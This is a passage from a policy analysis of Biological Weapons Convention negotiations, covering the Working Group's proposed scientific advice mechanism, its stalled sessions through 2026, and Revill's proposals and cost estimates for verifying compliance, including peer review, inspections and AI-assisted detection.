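The Ninth Review Conference decided to pair a science mechanism with one for Article X, which fits the study's view that a science mechanism would need to be part of a package. The Working Group had to design both. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair submitted that October, proposed a hybrid science mechanism. Each State Party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and produce a broad review. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then meet twice, for three days each time, and write a report with findings and recommendations. Both bodies would work by consensus but record minority views. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions.

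This is close to the 2021 hybrid, but in the study an ISU rapporteur writes up the open meeting, whereas in the draft the experts have to agree on the text themselves. The draft would also require the Review Conference to agree on the committee's members, whom a single chair would choose in the study. Assessed contributions would pay for committee members to take part, but the draft does not provide the same funding for the larger, open Review Group. Poorer countries might therefore have to take part in that group mainly online.

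The draft also provides for more staff. Its science annex includes three full-time ISU posts to support the mechanism, but another part of the draft spreads three new posts across both mechanisms and other tasks. At the study's cost per post, three posts would cost $565,740 a year, more than the total for any complete model in the study.

The likeness does not show that Revill's study shaped the draft, because a broad body feeding a small one is a fairly obvious compromise between two camps that had been submitting proposals for years. The influence of Russia's 2016 proposal is easier to trace, since the draft repeats its criteria for choosing committee members almost word for word. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings as CBW Events, writes in *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) that the chair also used the chemical weapons board as the basis for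 his proposal on the mechanism's reporting powers.

Under the draft, advice on a new AI tool would take about a year from the time governments asked for it, and up to two years if the tool appeared just after a yearly Meeting of States Parties. The Review Conference would set broad themes, and the yearly meeting could assign specific topics within them. The Review Group would meet within about three months, and the committee would report to the next yearly meeting. This would be much better than waiting for a Review Conference, but still slow compared with the pace of AI development.

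It would also depend on a yearly meeting that has barely functioned. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Russia's objections over observers prevented the meetings held between the 2022 Review Conference and December 2025 from adopting rules of procedure, so they did little more than schedule the next year's work. A mechanism that takes its questions from this meeting could receive none, however good its scientists are.

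### From deadlock to the last session

The Working Group missed its 2025 target. When its December session closed, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft and had just started on page 21 of 29. They had spent almost all of the last day on the Article X mechanism. CBW Events described much of the week as repetitive and singled out Iran for repeatedly reopening points on which no other delegation agreed with it. Treating the two mechanisms as a package had helped to get both onto the agenda, but now the science mechanism had to wait for the Article X one. The science annex came after the Article X annex in the October draft, so delegates probably never reached it in that reading.

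The chair called an extra session for February 2026, and another followed from 17 to 21 August. He opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the first day, delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks. The chair sent everyone home early to think about whether "they want to be serious".

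The remaining disputes over the scientific advice mechanism were mostly about control. Some delegations wanted it to report every year, while others wanted only the Review Conference, held every five years, to consider its reports, which would have restored much of the delay the mechanism was meant to remove. Only the United States still opposed a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the experts. Delegates also could not agree on what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest, or whether the nominating government should share the blame.

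Smaller groups made better progress. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that by the last day delegates had agreed on how to describe the Review Group's topics and on three paragraphs about the composition of the Reporting Committee. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, also reported progress on annual reporting and on compilations for Review Conferences. The ISU calculated that delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the whole draft, formally or informally. The figure overstates the progress, because the unsettled parts included some of the hardest, such as controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. Agreement on the individual parts also lapses if the whole report fails.

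During the same week, UNIDIR and the ISU brought in people with experience of other advisory bodies to discuss how the mechanism might work. According to UNIDIR's account, which does not mention Revill, they thought the chemical weapons board kept its independence and legitimacy partly because its 25 members serve in a personal capacity and for rotating terms. They also thought that recording a disagreement openly can be more useful than pressing for a single view. Another lesson, drawn from the UN Secretary-General's scientific board, was that advice has an effect only after someone has translated it for diplomats in short papers and informal briefings. Delegates had already accepted most of the draft by then, so these lessons will probably matter more for running the mechanism than for designing it. They also support the 2021 study's emphasis on briefings, which 37 of 40 survey respondents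 had rated important or essential.

The Working Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. The treaty then still had no standing scientific body. In a video address quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

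Even a successful session would not create a system for regular scientific advice, because the Working Group can only make recommendations. The Tenth Review Conference would have to decide in 2027. Between 14 and 16 December, the Meeting of States Parties was due to set the dates for that conference. In August the chair had suggested looking for ways to let the conference put parts of the report into effect immediately. Otherwise, some parts might have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

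Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the Ninth Review Conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". CBW Events reported that some delegates were already wondering about another forum, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as the obvious choice. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could discuss scientific advice there without balancing it against a cooperation mechanism. But they would lose the promise of cooperation, and 16 of the 17 non-aligned respondents in the 2021 survey had wanted scientific review to support cooperation.

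## How compliance with the treaty could be checked

Governments need verification to find out whether another government is using new biology to make weapons, because scientific advice covers only what that biology makes possible. Over more than a decade, Revill has moved from proposing friendly reviews between governments to examining inspection systems and cheaper alternatives. He doesn't believe any affordable system would be certain to catch every cheat, so much of his argument is about whether a partial system would still be worth having.

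### Why biology is hard to verify

The main difficulty is still that whether the treaty bans an activity depends on its purpose. In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022), Revill, Borrie and Lennane compared detecting an agent to a single piece of a jigsaw puzzle, and thought intent was much harder to establish.

The lists that chemical weapons inspectors use are only a partial model. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, thought that governments might agree on a similar list of biological agents, which would help them decide what to declare and inspect. But any list would miss new agents, and limits on amounts would achieve little, since a laboratory could go from below its limit to above it within a day.

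Biology is also done in too many places to inspect them all. Revill counts about 17,000 institutions that published biology papers in 2022. The negotiators of the failed protocol envisaged about 100 visits and inspections a year, and at that rate it would take 170 years to visit each institution once. Most of them pose no plausible threat, so a real system would visit far fewer, but someone would have to choose which ones. Modern equipment also makes visits less informative. Disposable production vessels let a plant switch quickly between products, so what inspectors see may tell them little about what the plant makes a month later.

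Companies also want to protect their trade secrets, as the protocol talks showed. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thought chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their industry's part in chemical weapons, a history biotechnology companies did not share.

### Reviews between governments

Revill's early answer was peer review, which avoided many of these difficulties because it did not attempt verification. France had proposed the idea at the 2011 Review Conference and then paid for UNIDIR to study it. In *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, Revill (2013) looked at five existing schemes, including those in which governments review one another's money-laundering controls and nuclear safety regulation. He designed a modular version for the BWC so that a government could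 choose how much of its work to open to review.

The basic module would cover national laws and regulations. The government under review would supply information, and a small team of experts nominated by other States Parties would assess it against agreed criteria. A more ambitious government could add export controls, laboratory security or oversight of research, and invite the team to see some facilities. The reviewers and the government would then agree on a report and present it to a meeting of States Parties. If they found serious gaps, the report would include deadlines and offers of help. A government that ignored the report would face no penalty other than embarrassment in front of other governments.

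The scheme would need money and political will but no new permanent organisation. It would intrude very little, because the host would choose which facilities visitors saw. That choice is also its main weakness as evidence of compliance, since a government with a secret weapons laboratory would show visitors other facilities. Revill recognised this problem and listed the fact that peer review "is not verification" as both an advantage and a disadvantage.

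Espona (2024), in *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, a UNIDIR report for which Revill provided editorial support, describes the six exercises that followed:

| Host | Date | Subject | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | December 2013 | Laboratory safety and security, export controls | Two laboratories |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | June to November 2015 | Military biodefence, legislation, laboratory safety and security | Five facilities |
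| Germany | August 2016 | Military biodefence | One military research institute |
| Morocco | May 2017 | Laboratory safety and security | Five institutions |
| Georgia | November 2018 | Biological research | One facility with a high-containment laboratory |
| Kyrgyzstan | August 2022 | Legislation, laboratory safety and security, cooperation | None listed |

Eight States Parties, about 4 per cent of the present membership, hosted exercises over nine years. Germany and the Benelux countries deserve some credit for opening up military biodefence, which Revill's doctoral research had shown to be missing from official discussions. Espona also found that the exercises brought together ministries and scientists who might otherwise not have discussed the treaty. But it was hard to tell whether the exercises had produced lasting change, and several governments doubted that an exercise could build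 general confidence when the host controlled its subject, guests and access.

Georgia's experience gives some support to the doubts about peer review. Its 2018 peer review exercise was meant to increase confidence in compliance, yet in May 2020 Russia's foreign ministry was still issuing statements about the Richard Lugar Centre, a Georgian public health laboratory. Revill and colleagues cite these statements as an example of the accusations that States Parties continue to make against each other. Peer review may reassure governments that are already fairly friendly, but it can do little to persuade one that thinks the visit is staged.

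### A package in place of the protocol

By 2022 Revill was considering measures that could also apply to unfriendly governments. Borrie and Lennane, his co-authors on *Back to the Future*, had both taken part in the protocol negotiations. The last negotiated version of the draft protocol had more than 1,200 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. The three pointed out that its designers had mainly wanted to detect large, secret state programmes and had paid little attention to terrorism, sabotage or assassination. They also doubted that the compromise text would have greatly improved confidence in compliance.

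They proposed three lines of work instead. Governments would repeat the VEREX study of the early 1990s with today's technology and a wider scope that included suspicious outbreaks and small covert attacks. They would also agree in advance on how to raise and investigate an accusation, including who could trigger an investigation and what access the team would have. To support both efforts, they would expand the secretariat, update the CBM forms, set up scientific review and increase cooperation under Article X.

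The proposal on procedures addresses the problem that investigators, however good their instruments, can't do their work if nobody has agreed to let them in. Revill and colleagues suggested starting with a political commitment to accept investigations, which governments could adopt sooner than a new treaty. An accused government could still break the commitment, but it would have to do so publicly.

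The three authors proposed less for what happens after an investigation. Complaints would still go to the Security Council, where permanent members hold vetoes. They thought a consensus recommendation from a Review Conference might influence the Council, but the accused government could block that consensus if it attended the conference.

### What inspectors would be looking for

Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, set out a working definition of verification for the new Working Group. The primer had funding from Effective Giving and the Chinese government. It defines verification as a process, agreed by all States Parties, of collecting and analysing data, which must relate to explicit obligations in the treaty. Experts can collect and analyse data fairly objectively, but the evidence will often fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Governments must then make a political judgement,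 drawing on other sources such as their own intelligence.

The primer covers only the ban on developing, producing and stockpiling weapons. It leaves out national legislation, cooperation under Article X and the investigation of alleged attacks, for which the UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism. This narrower scope makes the problem more manageable, but it excludes the cooperation that is usually seen as what states get in return for accepting the ban.

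Revill warned against looking for a copy of a Cold War programme. Past programmes varied widely in size and budget, and their weapons had purposes ranging from mass killing to economic sabotage. A new programme could use ordinary commercial equipment and would probably have a convincing peaceful explanation. It might not need much space, since about half of the world's 51 working laboratories at the highest containment level were smaller than a tennis court.

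Revill adapted a list of warning signs from a 2013 British paper. They include secretive facilities that publish no research, covert purchases of equipment, refusal to answer questions under Article V and persistent failure to submit CBM forms. Signs of good behaviour include open publication of biodefence research and effective national laws. Revill thought that few of these signs would mean much alone. Failure to submit CBM forms is an especially weak sign, because only 54 per cent of States Parties submitted them in 2023, a high figure by past standards, and an overworked ministry is a far more likely cause than a weapons programme.

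### What the newer tools can show

Some of the tools that VEREX examined have improved greatly. In the early 1990s, commercial satellite images had a resolution of roughly 5 to 10 metres, and buyers can now get them at 30 centimetres. These images can reveal new construction or a military exercise, but not what is happening inside a building, which is a serious limitation when the laboratory is the size of a tennis court.

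Open sources reveal more about what happens inside an institution. Analysts can search scientific papers, patents, laws, trade records and social media for patterns that don't fit a government's declarations. For example, if a large microbiology institute suddenly stops publishing, other governments have reason to ask why. The cause might be a weapons project, but it might equally be a commercial contract or a budget cut. Open sources are also easy to contaminate with false information, so investigators need to check them against physical evidence. Chemical weapons investigators in Syria used videos from social media alongside more traditional methods such as sampling.

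Microbial forensics, the analysis of microbes as evidence, developed quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators may be able to narrow down where a microbe came from by comparing a sample with reference collections. Related methods can read all the genetic material in a sample, including that of unknown pathogens, or look for signs of genetic engineering. These techniques are most useful after an outbreak or during a site visit. They can't locate a hidden programme that has released nothing, and evidence of engineering doesn't prove hostile intent because legitimate laboratories engineer microbes every day. A company might also object to a test that could expose its proprietary strains.

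Revill and colleagues concluded that no single tool would solve the problem and argued, as VEREX had, for using several together. They also concluded that governments would have to test and approve methods before a crisis. They cited Åke Sellström, another former weapons inspector, who cautioned about how much monitoring can achieve against small-scale activities in a distrusted country.

AI could help analysts search much larger collections of such data. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it or who would judge its findings. Governments would have to settle these questions before they could trust the results, and in the 1990s the rules for investigations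 caused some of the most bitter arguments of the protocol talks.

Even a very accurate AI detector would produce mostly false alarms if few facilities were breaking the treaty. Suppose 5 out of 10,000 facilities are in breach, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4 or 5 violators and about 100 innocent facilities, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real. People would still have to investigate every alarm, which would use up the whole yearly quota of visits in the protocol negotiators' plan.

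Combining tools could help because a second test with the same accuracy would cut the list to about four violators and one innocent facility, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. In practice the errors would often overlap, because a legitimate biodefence laboratory may look unusual in its purchases, publications and security arrangements. The 90 per cent figure would also be uncertain, because known weapons programmes are too few and too old to provide a good test, and a government that knew what the detector looked for would try to evade it.

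### Inspections and what they cost

In the primer, Revill estimated the cost of the traditional approach, in which governments declare relevant sites and inspectors visit them. The protocol negotiators expected an organisation of about 250 people to cost $30 million a year, or $53 million adjusted for inflation. The BWC's meetings and its four-person secretariat cost about $2.1 million in 2023. A small country that pays 0.025 per cent of the treaty's costs would owe about $13,000 a year for the 250-person organisation, compared with less than $100 for the hybrid science mechanism in the 2021 study.

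The chemical weapons organisation's spending suggests that the old estimate was realistic. Its budget of $81.2 million paid for 162 inspections, among other things, which comes to about $500,000 per inspection if all its costs are included. On the same basis, the protocol's organisation would have cost about $530,000 per visit. In his chapter of *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill wrote that an effective system would probably need a budget "several orders of magnitude" above the secretariat's. His own figures suggest a smaller increase, since the chemical organisation's whole budget is about 38 times the BWC's, and that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is about 195 times the BWC's.

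Governments disagree more about whether inspections are useful than about what they cost. Revill's chapter records that Russia and China supported routine inspections of industry, while Switzerland favoured regular visits. The United States doubted that routine inspections could reliably assess so many dual-use facilities, but in 2024 it showed some openness to a yearly programme of "familiarization visits" by a technical secretariat. These visits would involve briefings and a tour, so they would reveal less than an inspection. Visitors might still notice that a declared vaccine plant makes no vaccine.

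The chemical treaty's success has also made compromise harder. Donald Mahley, the American ambassador who delivered the 2001 rejection, later called the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross around the neck" of the protocol talks because so many delegates treated it as a model (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). In *Possible Models of BWC Verification*, Revill (2024) accepted that a similar system could increase confidence in compliance, but argued that other models might address States Parties' concerns better and perhaps cost less, depending on what those states wanted verification to do.

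### Disagreements about the purpose

*The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024), a UNIDIR report that Revill edited, presents four experts' views on how compliance could be checked. Their answers imply very different systems. Matthew Shearer of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought there was too much biology in the world for anyone to verify compliance comprehensively. He would use verification to check whether governments are carrying out their obligations, and would make judging whether a particular activity is forbidden a separate task. Evidence about laws and oversight is much easier to gather than evidence of intent, but a government could pass every check of this kind and still run a secret programme.

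Jeremy Littlewood, a Canadian policy analyst, gave priority to establishing whether someone had used biological weapons. He also thought that a single country or a group of allies could carry out verification, without necessarily treating every country alike. Such a system would probably be the quickest to set up, since it needs no consensus, but an accused government would have little reason to accept its rivals' verdict. Revill's definition of verification requires everyone's agreement, which excludes this system.

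Anastasia Malygina of Saint Petersburg State University considered voluntary declarations a form of transparency, not verification. She wanted mandatory reporting, an independent authority to check the reports and a legally binding protocol. Ajey Lele, an Indian defence researcher, also wanted a collectively agreed mechanism, one that applied consistently to all States Parties and protected peaceful research and commercial interests. These demands matter politically because many governments fear that voluntary schemes will become a permanent substitute for equal legal obligations.

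India is one of the governments that still support a comprehensive protocol. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a former Indian ambassador, defends that aim in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* but calls its prospects very dim. He suggests starting with a less ambitious menu of measures and improving it over time. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Creating a Verification Protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), an American competition entry, similarly recommended building a protocol in modules. Revill and the more flexible supporters of a protocol therefore agree on many of the early steps, even if they disagree about where these should lead.

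Revill concedes that no workable system could guarantee detection, but he argues that several measures together could considerably raise confidence in compliance and give governments a way to investigate credible accusations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the treaty can't be verified at all, which some governments still held in 1991, more than two decades after Britain had made a similar argument. He thinks the system has to make membership more valuable to a country's security than staying outside.

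This is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't fully address the fear of false reassurance. If inspectors picked 100 of 17,000 institutions at random each year, a given laboratory would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of a visit that year. A laboratory that was cheating could accept that risk and cite its clean record as evidence of innocence. A partial system would therefore depend heavily on choosing the right sites to inspect, and on officials never presenting the absence of findings as proof of compliance.

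In late 2024 the Working Group's chair proposed that the new science mechanism study only compliance and verification until the 2027 Review Conference. This might have turned some of these disputes into technical work, and it would have been close to the second VEREX that Revill and his co-authors had wanted. But one delegation blocked the special conference needed to set up the mechanism.

Trial inspections may be easier to arrange, because willing countries can hold them without consensus. Brazil and the United Kingdom carried out a practice visit together in 1996, and trials had already helped to shape the inspection system for chemical weapons. Revill proposed that interested countries from different regions run new trials openly and report to the Working Group. They could measure what a visit costs, how much inspectors learn and which commercial secrets they can avoid seeing. Some hosts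 would have to agree to simulate cheating to test whether inspectors would notice it.
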